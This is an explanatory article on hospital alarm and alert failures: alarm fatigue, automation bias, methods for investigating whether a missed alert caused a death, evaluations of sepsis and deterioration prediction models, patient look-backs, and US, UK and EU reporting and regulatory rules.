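Some kinds of warning are false so often that dismissing them rarely does harm. A 2006 paper in the *American Journal of Emergency Medicine*, which Kowalczyk cites, found that 99.4% of monitor alarms in one emergency department were false. Fewer than 1% of alarms for patients with chest pain changed their care.

Roger Mark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed the records of 447 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and found that 43% of their crisis alarms, the most urgent a monitor can produce, were false. Coughing or turning in bed had set off some of them. That is a high rate for such urgent alarms, but more than half were real, so a nurse who dismissed crisis alarms like other alarms would be wrong most of the time.

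Drug alerts are harder to judge, because the clinician may already have considered the danger. Researchers tracked the eye movements of 10 pharmacists during 567 checks of drug orders. Each alert appeared after the pharmacist had finished verifying the order, and the pharmacists changed no orders afterwards. They spent an average of 14 seconds longer on orders with alerts and called 62% of the alerts unhelpful. The alerts prevented no errors in this sample, but an alert of this kind is useful only when the pharmacist's first check has missed something, and these pharmacists may have missed nothing during the study.

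Whether staff were reasonable to dismiss an alarm is a separate question from whether the patient was harmed. Kowalczyk describes a patient who died after a monitor sounded at least 19 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms over nearly two hours. Staff temporarily silenced the alarms at the nurses' station and, according to the manufacturer, Philips, did not provide the treatment the patient needed. In other cases, staff silenced an alarm after checking on the patient, or because the patient had refused treatment if their heart failed, but the action in the log is the same. Cynthia Lacker, who analysed Pennsylvania's reports for ECRI, cautioned that many of the patients in them were elderly and extremely ill, so it was unclear whether a prompt response would have saved them.

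### When staff trust the silence

Staff can also make the opposite mistake and rely too heavily on a system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output over other evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, as Levitt did, or to overlook a danger because no warning appeared.

Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at San Francisco State University, tested experienced airline pilots in a flight simulator. A warning light indicated an engine fire, but several other instruments suggested the warning was false. All 21 pilots who saw the light shut down the healthy engine. In interviews, two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire on their displays, although there had been none, an error Mosier called "phantom memory".

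The experiment involved pilots and a false warning, so it does not directly show how nurses respond to silence. Wachter also describes a shipping accident that is a closer match. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after a frayed cable disabled its satellite navigation. The ship was 17 miles off course, and the crew had missed about half a dozen visible clues over more than 30 hours. Bryan and colleagues found a similar belief at Massachusetts General, where staff thought the monitors would always sound for a lethal rhythm, so a quiet monitor seemed to mean the patient was safe.

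It is also risky for doctors to treat the absence of an alert as approval of a drug order. Tests in American hospitals found that record systems missed up to 39% of potentially harmful orders and gave no alert for 13% of potentially fatal ones.

People learn from experience how far to trust a particular system. They start to disregard warnings after frequent false alerts, and they stop checking after a long run of correct results. Both happened in the Septra case. UCSF's drug alerts were so often unimportant that two professionals dismissed a correct one, and the robot and barcodes were so reliable that nobody later in the process questioned the dose. Alarms sound constantly in intensive care, and one nurse told Wachter that she would be really worried if none were going off.

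Reducing false alerts could therefore make automation bias worse, because staff would have more reason to trust the system and less practice working without it. Hospitals should still reduce false alerts, but they should also tell staff which dangers a system cannot detect, especially once its warnings have become more accurate.

### Reducing the burden

Wachter recommends reviewing alerts one at a time and removing any that clinicians always dismiss, because each unnecessary alert makes people less likely to notice the next.

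A hospital has to judge from a limited sample whether an alert is always useless. Suppose reviewers read the charts behind 300 alerts of one type and find that none was useful. The true share of useful alerts could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 300 (0.99^300). If the alert appears 10,000 times a year, removing it could lose as many as 100 useful warnings. To reduce that limit to 10 a year, the hospital would have to review about 3,000 alerts without finding a useful one. A sample of 300 may be enough for a warning about a minor interaction, but it is too small for a danger that can kill within hours.

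How a hospital groups its alerts also affects which warnings it loses when it removes some. Lucca dismissed a dose alert, and UCSF might well have found that doctors dismissed nearly all dose alerts. Removing the whole category would have removed the correct warning too. A better rule would treat a dose 20% above the usual limit differently from one 38 times too high, perhaps by logging the first without a pop-up and blocking the second until a pharmacist had spoken to the doctor.

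Hospitals can prevent some unnecessary alerts without removing any rules. Baysari, Reckmann and colleagues audited 2,209 active drug orders at a Sydney teaching hospital and found that 600 (27.2%) had triggered at least one alert. Most of the alerts were for duplicate treatment. A third of these duplicate alerts, or 20.2% of all alerts, were technically preventable, because they appeared only when prescribers had not used the system's functions for such orders. Training or a simpler screen could prevent them while keeping the check for real duplicates.

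A short delay before a monitor's alarm sounds can filter out brief disturbances. After a hospital complained that a General Electric monitor sounded at the slightest change in a baby's readings, the company changed the software so that hospitals could delay the alarm by 5 to 15 seconds. Wachter also suggests comparing measurements. When a child in intensive care brushes their teeth, the monitor may record a false heart rate of 200, but the blood pressure reading does not change. Software that used both readings could detect the error.

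#### Levels of severity

Cockpit designers rank warnings strictly by priority and work hard to avoid false ones, so fewer than 10% of flights have any alert at all, according to passages from Wachter's book posted on Isegoria. A hospital ward could not match that rate because its patients are already ill.

Ranking alarms also creates a danger, because staff may learn that the lower levels can wait. At St. Elizabeth's Medical Center in Boston, the cables on a patient's chest came loose after surgery. The monitor sounded only a low-pitched beep because it classed a loose cable as a minor problem. By the time nurses found the patient, she had stopped breathing. State investigators described staff who lacked "a sense of urgency to address low- and mid-level alarms", Kowalczyk reported. The two beeps at Massachusetts General were also below the crisis level. A loose cable or flat battery is a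 minor equipment fault, but it prevents every more serious alarm for that patient from sounding, so it should rank as high as the dangers it can hide.

#### Giving the job to someone

After the 2010 death, Massachusetts General assigned nurses to watch the central monitors on each unit. Southcoast Health System, which runs Tobey Hospital, hired dedicated monitor-watchers at a cost of $1 million in the first year. Naming the person responsible should help where everyone had assumed a colleague would respond. But the watcher still has to find a free nurse, and can also grow used to false alarms.

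Massachusetts General also began assessing each patient's need for a monitor every day, using four categories that ranged from continuous monitoring to none. It adjusted some default settings to reduce nuisance alarms. Bryan and colleagues give no before-and-after figures for alarms, response times or missed emergencies, so their account cannot show whether the changes made patients safer.

After a patient's death, UMass Memorial Medical Center in Worcester sent alarms to nurses' pagers and mobile phones and planned to connect fewer patients to monitors, according to The Boston Globe (2011). A second patient later died in another case involving alarm fatigue, as the paper reported in *‘Alarm fatigue’ a factor in 2nd death*. The second death is a reason not to assume that the reforms worked, but it does not prove that they failed, since they may have prevented other deaths. To find out whether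 they worked, the hospital would have had to count the emergencies that staff missed among all its patients, including those it had taken off monitors, who could no longer appear in any alarm log.

Improvements in alarm safety can also fade. The Joint Commission made alarm safety one of its national goals in 2004 and dropped it the next year, believing that hospitals had largely solved the problem. By early 2010, its engineers were seeing the problem return. Training may be part of the reason. ECRI has called staff education on alarm settings the "first and most important step", while its analyst Lacker called education the "weakest intervention". Both views can be right if training must come first but is not enough by itself.

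### Testing a claim of alert fatigue

The term "alert fatigue" can be applied to almost any warning that nobody answered. The Massachusetts Nurses Association's *State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts* includes the case of Linda Knyff, aged 47, whose breathing tube came out in January 2009. Her monitor had apparently malfunctioned and was not setting off alarms at the nurses' station. Icons and other alarms should have drawn attention to the malfunction, so fatigue may have played a part. But an inquiry that blamed only fatigue would not explain why the monitor failed.

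Before accepting the label, an investigator should compare it with the alternatives. Each predicts something different in the records.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff could not hear or recognise the warning | Low volume, or two alarms with the same sound | Staff in the same positions notice it in a test |
| Habituation | The same people responded less as they met more of these alerts | They usually responded promptly to this type of alert |
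| Overload | Slow responses cluster in busy periods | Responses are as slow on quiet shifts |
| Wrong recipient | It went to someone off duty, or to a group with no named responder | A named person on duty received it |
| Reasonable dismissal | Someone had checked the patient, or these alerts are almost never true | It contained an obvious sign of danger, such as a 38-fold dose |

Checking the first row requires a physical test as well as a log, because the log records that a monitor produced a sound but not how far the sound travelled. Investigators can play the alarm at the recorded volume during a normal busy morning, with people standing where the nurses were. After the death at Massachusetts General, engineers checked unit by unit whether alarms were audible.

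An investigator who suspects habituation needs to count the alerts that the people involved had received, by type. UCSF's 30,000 alerts a month were spread across all its doctors, so the total is weak evidence of Lucca's own exposure. The investigator would want to know how many dose alerts she had seen in the previous month, how many had led her to change an order, and how long she kept each one open. If she had stopped to read most of them, something else probably distracted her that day. If she had closed 200 in a row, each within two seconds, habituation would be a much better explanation.

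To determine whether overload slowed the response to an alert, investigators need to compare shifts. They can use staffing records and alert logs to check whether the same nurses answered the same alarm faster when they had fewer patients. Data from one busy night isn't enough, because the response might have been just as slow on a quiet one.

To judge whether a clinician's dismissal of an alert was reasonable, reviewers should read the charts for a random sample of similar alerts without knowing which patients were harmed. They should see only what the clinician could have known at the time. Otherwise, knowing the outcome will make the danger look more obvious than it was.

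Interviews help establish what staff believed, but they are weak evidence about whether someone heard a sound. Most of the pilots in Mosier's study remembered signs that had never appeared, and a nurse may forget a beep that she heard hundreds of times a day. When ten nurses cannot recall an alarm, they may not have heard it, or they may have heard it and taken no notice. Investigators should interview them separately, before showing them the monitor's log.

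The last check is whether fewer false alerts would have changed what happened. At Massachusetts General, they might have changed how nurses responded to the two beeps, if the nurses could hear them, but the crisis alarm would still have been off. The hospital fixed that problem within a day of the death by disabling the off switch on about 1,100 monitors, and it didn't first have to determine how much alarm fatigue its nurses had.

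## Whether a working alert would have helped, and who else was affected

Disabling the crisis alarm's off switch at Massachusetts General protected later patients, but did not show whether the alarm would have saved the man who died. A nurse might have had time to reach him, but he was 89 and recovering from surgery, and might have died anyway. Before investigators blame a fault for a death, they have to establish that the system failed, that the failure delayed treatment, and that the delay caused the death. Each needs its own evidence, but investigators often treat proof that the system failed as proof of all three.

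In Emily Harkleroad's case, the new screen had a defect, and she probably died because her anticoagulant was delayed. The link between the defect and the delay is weak, because staff had already recognised the likely diagnosis and other errors held up the drug. In the Ohio case, the software fault clearly kept the patient out of the queue for further calls. VA OIG concluded only that the lack of contact may have contributed to the death, because nobody can know whether another call would have reached the patient or prevented the overdose.

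### The chance of rescue

Suppose a patient dies of sepsis on a ward, and investigators find that a coding error stopped the alert. They estimate a 90% chance that a working alert would have reached a clinician, a 50% chance that the clinician would then have treated the patient earlier, and a 20% chance that earlier treatment would have saved the patient's life. By these estimates, a working alert would have had a 9% chance of preventing the death (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2).

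| Situation | Alert delivered | Care changes | Earlier care saves the patient | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 90% | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| Delivery always works | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Doctors already suspected sepsis | 90% | 10% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Nobody suspected it, and the ward usually responds well | 90% | 80% | 20% | 14.4% |

The delivery estimate can come from paging logs for other alerts that month, and the response estimate from what the same ward did after similar alerts. The last figure, the chance that earlier treatment would have saved the patient, is the hardest to estimate, and investigators can easily take the wrong number from a medical study. If 30% of patients die with late treatment and 24% with early treatment, early treatment saves 6 of every 100 patients treated. But this patient died after late treatment, and so belongs to the 30 of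 every 100 who do. Early treatment would have saved 6 of those 30, so the right figure is 20%, not 6%.

Investigators should give a range, because small disagreements about each estimate can make a large difference once the estimates are multiplied. Estimates of 80%, 30% and 10% give a 2.4% chance of rescue, while 95%, 70% and 40% give almost 27%.

They should also assume a realistic response from the ward rather than immediate treatment. In the earlier sepsis case with the late blood pressure entry, prompt filing would have triggered the page at about 02:13. Treatment actually took 69 minutes after the page, so the patient would have received the first dose at about 03:22, which is 148 minutes earlier than they did.

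Civil courts commonly ask whether the failure more likely than not caused the harm, and a 9% chance of rescue falls far short of that test. If the same fault silenced alerts for 200 patients who died, and each had a 9% chance of rescue, a working system would have saved about 18 of them. An inquiry that examined each death separately could correctly find every time that the fault probably made no difference, and still miss about 18 avoidable deaths.

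### Hindsight and earlier suspicion

People who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, an error known as hindsight bias. Suppose 400 patients on a ward have a fast pulse and a slight fever during one year, and eight of them die. A reviewer who reads only those eight charts will find the same warning signs in every one and may conclude that any competent nurse would have acted, without seeing that the 392 patients who survived had the same signs.

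Knowing the outcome can inflate all the estimates in the calculation. In hindsight, it can seem certain that someone would have noticed the missing alert and that treatment would have worked. One way to guard against this is to show reviewers each record only up to the moment when the alert should have appeared, and to include records of similar patients who recovered. Before learning the outcome, the reviewers write down what they think was wrong, what they would have done next, and how likely the patient was to die.

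Whether a working alert would have helped can depend more on what the clinicians already suspected than on anything about the software. An order for blood cultures, a call to a senior doctor or a line in the nursing notes may show that someone suspected sepsis before the alert was due. The alert would then have given them little new information, although it might still have brought help from another team or moved the patient up a queue. Investigators also have to check what the clinicians did next, because a doctor who wrote "possible sepsis" and then left for another emergency might have needed the reminder.

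If a hospital stopped calculating warning scores by hand because software would do it, a broken alert leaves patients with less protection than they had before. The inquiry should therefore compare what happened with what would have happened under the old manual checks, as well as with a working alert.

### Comparing patients whose alerts got a response

Studies of whether alerts save lives could replace some of this guesswork, but their results depend heavily on which patients they compare. Comparing patients whose clinicians responded to an alert with patients whose clinicians did not respond provides weak evidence.

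In the best-known study of this kind, Adams and colleagues tested a sepsis alert called TREWS at five American hospitals. They examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the result is stronger evidence about alerts that staff left unanswered than about alerts that never appeared. Clinicians may also have confirmed the alert sooner when the sepsis was typical and easy to treat, or when the department was quiet, and either would improve survival regardless of the alert.

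*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised Korean trial, has a similar problem. Of 2,906 ward patients with a high-risk alert, the 1,409 who were reassessed or treated within 24 hours formed the "guided" group, and the rest formed the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrests occurred in about 15 guided patients (1.06%) and about 31 usual care patients (2.07%). But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, would by definition be in the usual care group. Unless the researchers corrected for this, some of the difference comes from the way they formed the groups.

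### Comparing before and after

Another approach is to compare all patients from before and after a hospital introduces an alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) did this for COMPOSER, a sepsis model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 705 days before the alert was introduced and 1,152 from the 145 days after. A statistical model predicted what would have happened without the alert, based on trends, seasons and patients' illnesses.

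| | Before | Predicted without the alert | Observed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Transfers to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The bundle is a standard set of tests and treatments with time limits. The researchers estimated that 22 additional patients survived, based on the 1.9-percentage-point gap between predicted and observed mortality. More than half of that gap depends on the prediction that mortality would have risen. Mortality fell 0.8 points from the period before the alert, which is equivalent to about nine fewer deaths.

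The rise in treatment also looks too small to explain 22 survivors. About 58 of the 1,152 patients (5%) received the full bundle because of the change. If they had the average predicted risk, only about seven of them would have died without it. Faster treatment of other patients could account for some of the rest. Boussina and colleagues found that patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse answered the alert with "Will Notify MD Immediately". For example, the expected wait for one 80-year-old man was 7.7 hours after that answer and 14.5 hours after "No Infection Suspected". But nurses probably gave the first answer for patients who looked infected, and those patients would get antibiotics sooner anyway.

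An alert can also change who counts as having sepsis. If the definition relies on cultures and antibiotics, and the alert prompts doctors to order more of them, more mild cases are counted and the death rate falls even if no lives are saved. The San Diego departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the alert and 7.9 after it, while deaths stayed at about 0.74 or 0.75 a day. Winter infections may explain the additional patients, because the later period ran from December to April. The two groups were also equally ill by the study's measures, which makes a large influx of mild cases less likely. Investigators should still ask for the number of deaths as well as the death rate.

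The fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months and did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. They reported no other improvement projects during the period.

### The 11-hospital study

A larger study in *NEJM AI*, led by Thomas Nahass, evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The index recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes. When a patient reached the highest risk category, the hospitals had it call a rapid response team, which brings critical care staff to the bedside. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, announced that mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Response teams attended 37.5% of these stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive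 care did not rise significantly.

After adjustment for differences in the patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Applying that reduction to the original mortality gives about 19.8%, so the adjustment accounts for roughly a quarter of the fall to 18.6%. The additional team visits are unlikely to explain all of the remaining fall. Per 100 stays, there were about 12 more with a visit and 3.3 fewer deaths, so the teams would have had to save more than one in four of the additional patients they saw. That is more than the share who would have died on average, although teams may also have reached some patients sooner whom they would have seen anyway.

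Much else changed at these hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health itself credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls. AONL, an association of nursing leaders, reported in a notice titled *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* that the health system had also introduced a sepsis alert and begun reviewing patients' deaths. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the flagship hospital began validating the index in February 2023, while the health system was still completing its move to Epic's record software.

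A before-and-after study cannot separate the effects of these changes. If most of the benefit came from training and awareness, a patient whose alert failed would still have had trained staff nearby, and an inquiry that applied the 18% figure to that patient's death would overstate the harm done by the missing alert.

### Better comparisons

Patients just below an alert threshold make a useful comparison group. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a score of 60 triggered a red alert at RWJBarnabas. A patient who scores 59 is almost as ill as one who scores 60 and is treated by the same staff in the same month, but gets no red alert. A sharp difference in deaths between patients at or just above 60 and those just below it would be strong evidence that the alert caused it. The health system's announcement doesn't give death rates for patients just below the threshold. Those rates would help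 show how much mortality was falling for other reasons.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to the same index on four general medical wards at one academic hospital. Its main outcome was how often patients needed a response team, intensive care or resuscitation. The New Jersey hospitals wanted the alert to bring more response-team visits, so a visit could count as a bad outcome in one study and as the treatment in the other. The method also measures the effect only near the threshold, so an inquiry into the death of a patient who scored 85 would learn little from it.

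Researchers can also use wards or hospitals without the alert as a comparison. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in which software calculated alerts for everyone but sent them for only one group. *Digital innovation in healthcare* compares four English hospital trusts. Three introduced sepsis screening tools, two of them digital, and the fourth introduced an electronic record without a screening tool. This helps separate the effect of an alert from that of a new record system.

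Hospitals can also introduce a system on different dates. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 analysis of 164,761 admissions to three Korean hospitals, reports that ward cardiac arrests fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15% after each hospital introduced a prediction system. The fall in deaths matters more, because ward cardiac arrests can also fall when more patients move to intensive care or decide against resuscitation, neither of which necessarily means that more patients survive.

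Random assignment gives the strongest evidence. SCREEN, a trial in Saudi Arabia, tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five hospitals. According to the trial's *Statistical analysis plan*, the software ran on every ward, but the alert was hidden from all staff for the first two months. It then became visible on five more wards every two months, in random order. In the fifth period, for example, staff could see alerts on 20 wards but not on the other 25. Comparing wards in the same months helped during the COVID-19 pandemic, though some wards took on coronavirus patients and so changed in ways that others did not.

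Arabi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, among about 60,000 patients, those on wards with visible alerts had a 15% lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Alerts can therefore save lives, at least in hospitals like these. If the alerts caused no deaths, they prevented about 15 of every 100 deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

That 15% already accounts for late and ignored alerts, so an investigator who applies it to a patient whose alert was broken should not multiply it by the chance that the alert would have been delivered and the chance that staff would have responded. It is also an average over all ward patients, many of whom never had sepsis, so it cannot replace a review of the individual case.

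An inquiry should not assume that an alert saves lives because it predicts deterioration well. *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts* describes an earlier six-month study by Kollef and colleagues in which calls to a response team shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol for another randomised trial, notes that American Heart Association guidance on warning scores and response teams relies mainly on trials in children.

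### Finding the other patients

The same fault may have affected other people, whatever investigators conclude about one death. A look-back, the search for those people, starts by defining the fault precisely, including the software version, sites, dates, and the data that produced the wrong result. In the Boston amiodarone fault, the affected patients had the drug's new code in their records, had taken the drug for at least a year and had no recent thyroid test. The search could therefore start in November 2010, a year after the code changed. A search for everyone on amiodarone would have included many patients whose alerts still worked.

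The team can test its definition on the patient whose case prompted the inquiry. If the search does not return that patient, the definition is wrong or the patient's alert failed for another reason.

The search for other affected patients should start with everyone exposed to the fault. A search based on complaints would miss people who never knew that a warning was due, and one based on diagnoses would miss those whose illness nobody recognised. The search should include patients who have died, moved away or transferred to another hospital, as well as those whose alerts arrived late. Logs preserved at the start of the investigation can also help identify these patients.

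Identifying everyone affected by a fault can be a large task, as it was with the Department of Veterans Affairs' new record system. At a medical center in Spokane, Washington, the system sent more than 11,000 orders for care to a queue that staff did not know to check, and it did not alert the clinicians who had placed them. The VA's Office of Inspector General reported in 2022 that a clinical review had identified 149 cases of harm. One was a homeless patient at risk of suicide whose psychiatric follow-up was never scheduled. Counting every misdirected order as a harmed patient would have greatly overstated the harm, but waiting for complaints would probably have missed many of the 149 cases.

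Once the team has its list, it can rerun the corrected software on each patient's data and then have clinicians read the charts. Suppose a laboratory changes the unit for lactate, and for 100 days a sepsis model reads dangerous results as low ones. The numbers might narrow like this:

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a lactate result during the fault | 4,000 |
| Would have had an alert but got none | 300 |
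| Were not yet receiving treatment for sepsis when the alert was due | 120 |
| Died in hospital, out of those 120 | 30 |

The other 180 patients were already receiving treatment, but the team should read a sample of their charts to check whether an alert would have sped it up.

#### Whom to recall and tell

Hospitals should first recall the patients doctors can still help. Most patients who had sepsis months ago have recovered or died, so an urgent recall would help few of them. A patient on amiodarone who missed a thyroid test may still need one, and the hospital should arrange it directly. Relying on others to ask is risky. Philips, for example, reprocessed heart recordings only when a doctor's practice requested it.

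In the lactate example, the hospital should tell all 300 patients, or their families, because each patient went without a warning the hospital had meant them to have. Individual letters to the other 3,700 would mostly cause worry about a fault that did not change their care, though a public notice would let anyone ask. The team should speak first to the families of the 30 who died, and should tell them if it cannot say whether an alert would have made a difference.

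#### Estimating the harm

Some patients die of sepsis even with prompt warnings, so attributing all 30 deaths to the fault would overstate its effect. The team needs to know how often similar patients died when the alert worked. If 20% of untreated patients who got an alert before the fault later died, 24 deaths would be expected among 120 patients, which leaves an estimated six additional deaths. With so few patients, the uncertainty from chance alone ranges from no additional deaths to about 15. The comparison could also mislead if patients were sicker or the hospital was short of staff during the fault.

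Counting a death only if the fault more likely than not caused it could produce the opposite error. Reviewers might estimate that a working alert would have given each of the 30 patients a 20% chance of being saved. No death would pass the 50% test, so the official count would be zero, even though a working alert would have been expected to prevent six of the deaths.

Each method can be used to check the other. If the reviewers' estimates added up to 20 deaths but the comparison still gave six, hindsight bias would be a likely explanation. The team could test for it by asking the same reviewers to judge a mixture of these charts and charts from before the fault, without telling them the outcomes.

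## Who must be told and who investigates from outside

A look-back finds only patients of the hospital that runs it. If other hospitals use the same software, their patients remain at risk until the manufacturer or a regulator learns of the fault. Many legal reporting deadlines start when someone realises that a device may have contributed to harm. This can happen years after a missed alert, so a hospital can meet every deadline and still report too late to prevent further harm.

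### The main routes

In the United States, the FDA collects reports about medical devices, and the Joint Commission collects reports of sentinel events, its term for deaths and severe harm unrelated to the natural course of an illness. Hospitals can also report in confidence to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that analyses incidents. In England, NHS staff record incidents in the national Learn From Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) service. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, takes reports through its Yellow Card scheme.

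| Who reports | To whom | By when | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital, after a death that a device may have contributed to | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days | An edited report in the FDA's MAUDE database |
| US hospital, after a serious injury of this kind | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days | The manufacturer's later report |
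| Manufacturer in the US, after a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if repeated | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | An edited report in MAUDE |
| Manufacturer in the US, when it corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk | FDA | 10 working days | A recall notice and class |
| Accredited US hospital, after a sentinel event | Joint Commission | Reporting is voluntary, but the hospital's own analysis is due in 45 business days | National totals |
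| US healthcare provider | Patient safety organisation | Voluntary, no deadline | Anonymised findings |
| NHS trust | LFPSE | No fixed number of days | National alerts and summaries |
| Clinician, patient or relative in the UK | MHRA, by Yellow Card | Voluntary, no deadline | Safety notices, if the MHRA acts |
| Manufacturer in Great Britain, after a serious incident | MHRA | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | Safety notices |
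| Organisation that receives a coroner's report on preventing deaths | The coroner | 56 days, unless the coroner extends it | Usually the report and the reply |
| Organisation that receives an HSSIB recommendation | HSSIB | The date HSSIB sets | HSSIB's report and usually the reply |
| Care provider in England, after a notifiable safety incident | The patient or family | As soon as reasonably practicable | Nothing |
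| Manufacturer in the EU, after a serious incident | National device authority | The same limits as in Great Britain | Safety notices |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system in the EU | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No routine publication |

The American device deadlines come from Parts 803 and 806 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the British ones from regulations that took effect in June 2025. The European ones are in Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation and Article 73 of the AI Act. The Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013 set the 56-day limit.

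These periods can add up. If an American hospital realises on Monday 1 June 2026 that a failed alarm may have contributed to a serious injury, it has until 15 June to tell the manufacturer, which then has until 15 July to tell the FDA. The FDA could lawfully learn of the problem 44 days after the hospital did. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had to tell the FDA directly by 15 June.

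The FDA classifies recalls by how dangerous the product could be, not by how many patients it has already harmed. Class I means there is a reasonable probability that using the product will cause serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers products unlikely to cause harm. A product can stay in use during a recall while the manufacturer corrects it, as Philips's heart-monitoring service did.

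Article 73 has little practical effect yet. It applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for these systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes sorting emergency calls and patients by urgency, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a death involving an AI medical device will normally be handled under the medical device rules, because Article 73 limits the extra reports on such devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The Act is also not meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people, which could exclude many expert systems.

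Article 73 could directly help investigators by requiring a provider, after a serious incident, to tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

### Software that is not a device

A missed alert may not trigger a device report at all, because much decision-support software is not legally a medical device. In 2016, the US Congress excluded software from the definition if it meets four conditions:

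- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January. The examples below come from an FDA staff briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), and Innolitics' transcription of the guidance, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

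| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke, based on the patient's record | Device | It gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision |
| Deterioration alert based on hourly oxygen and heart rate readings | Device | Repeated readings form a pattern, and the decision is urgent |
| Score for the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | The professional has too little time to review the basis |
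| Similar score for future cardiovascular risk, with no urgent decision | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | It gives a single output, but the professional has time to consider it |
| Drug interaction warning | Not a device, if the professional can review its basis | It helps the professional avoid a known danger |
| Low potassium warning when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Not a device, on the same condition | It flags a result outside limits set in advance |
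| Reminder about a screening or routine blood test | Not a device, on the same condition | It applies a practice guideline |

By this reading, neither of the Boston alerts that stopped working, for thyroid tests and for lead tests, would have counted as a device. If a child had suffered lead poisoning because the reminder had stopped, the hospital would probably have had no duty to tell the FDA. A hospital might also have no duty to report a patient's heart attack after a long-term risk score wrongly rated the patient as low-risk.

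The 2026 revision lets more products avoid device rules. To do so under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The FDA now accepts a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, and a risk score no longer triggers regulation automatically. The agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered unusual for changes of this size.

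The test for urgent alerts is whether the professional has enough time to consider the reasons for the recommendation, and there is no exact cutoff in hours. Cooley gives a response within 24 hours as an example of an immediate response, but FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that a warning of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily make software a device.

The FDA keeps urgent alerts under regulation because automation bias increases when people have too little time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the FDA's only support for this concern is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The article is weak evidence about hospitals, but the staff's misplaced trust in the monitors at Massachusetts General showed that the danger is real.

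Software that advises patients does not qualify for the 2016 exclusion, although other FDA policies may exempt it. A product's legal status also depends on its intended purpose, so a chatbot whose maker disclaims any medical use may be hard to classify.

The guidance is not binding, and the manufacturer makes the first judgement about its own product. So an investigator should not assume that a particular sepsis model has FDA authorisation just because the FDA lists sepsis alarms as devices. It is better to search the FDA's databases for the product and ask the vendor to explain the product's legal status in writing. If that status is disputed, the hospital can still send the FDA a voluntary report.

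### Two English safety standards that nobody enforces

HSSIB found a similar gap in its investigation of electronic prescribing. In the UK, the manufacturer decides whether its software is a medical device, and no regulator routinely checks the decision. Yellow Card accepts reports only about devices. The MHRA told HSSIB that it had received none about electronic prescribing, although it had contacted every manufacturer after a 2022 recommendation and tried to improve reporting.

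The screen a clinician reads may not be classified as a medical device. For example, a prescribing system may rely on the main patient record to check for an allergy and then display the result. The patient record is a device because it performs the check, but the prescribing system may not be. If a warning fails to appear, the fault could be in either product or in the connection between them, and staff may not know which one to report.

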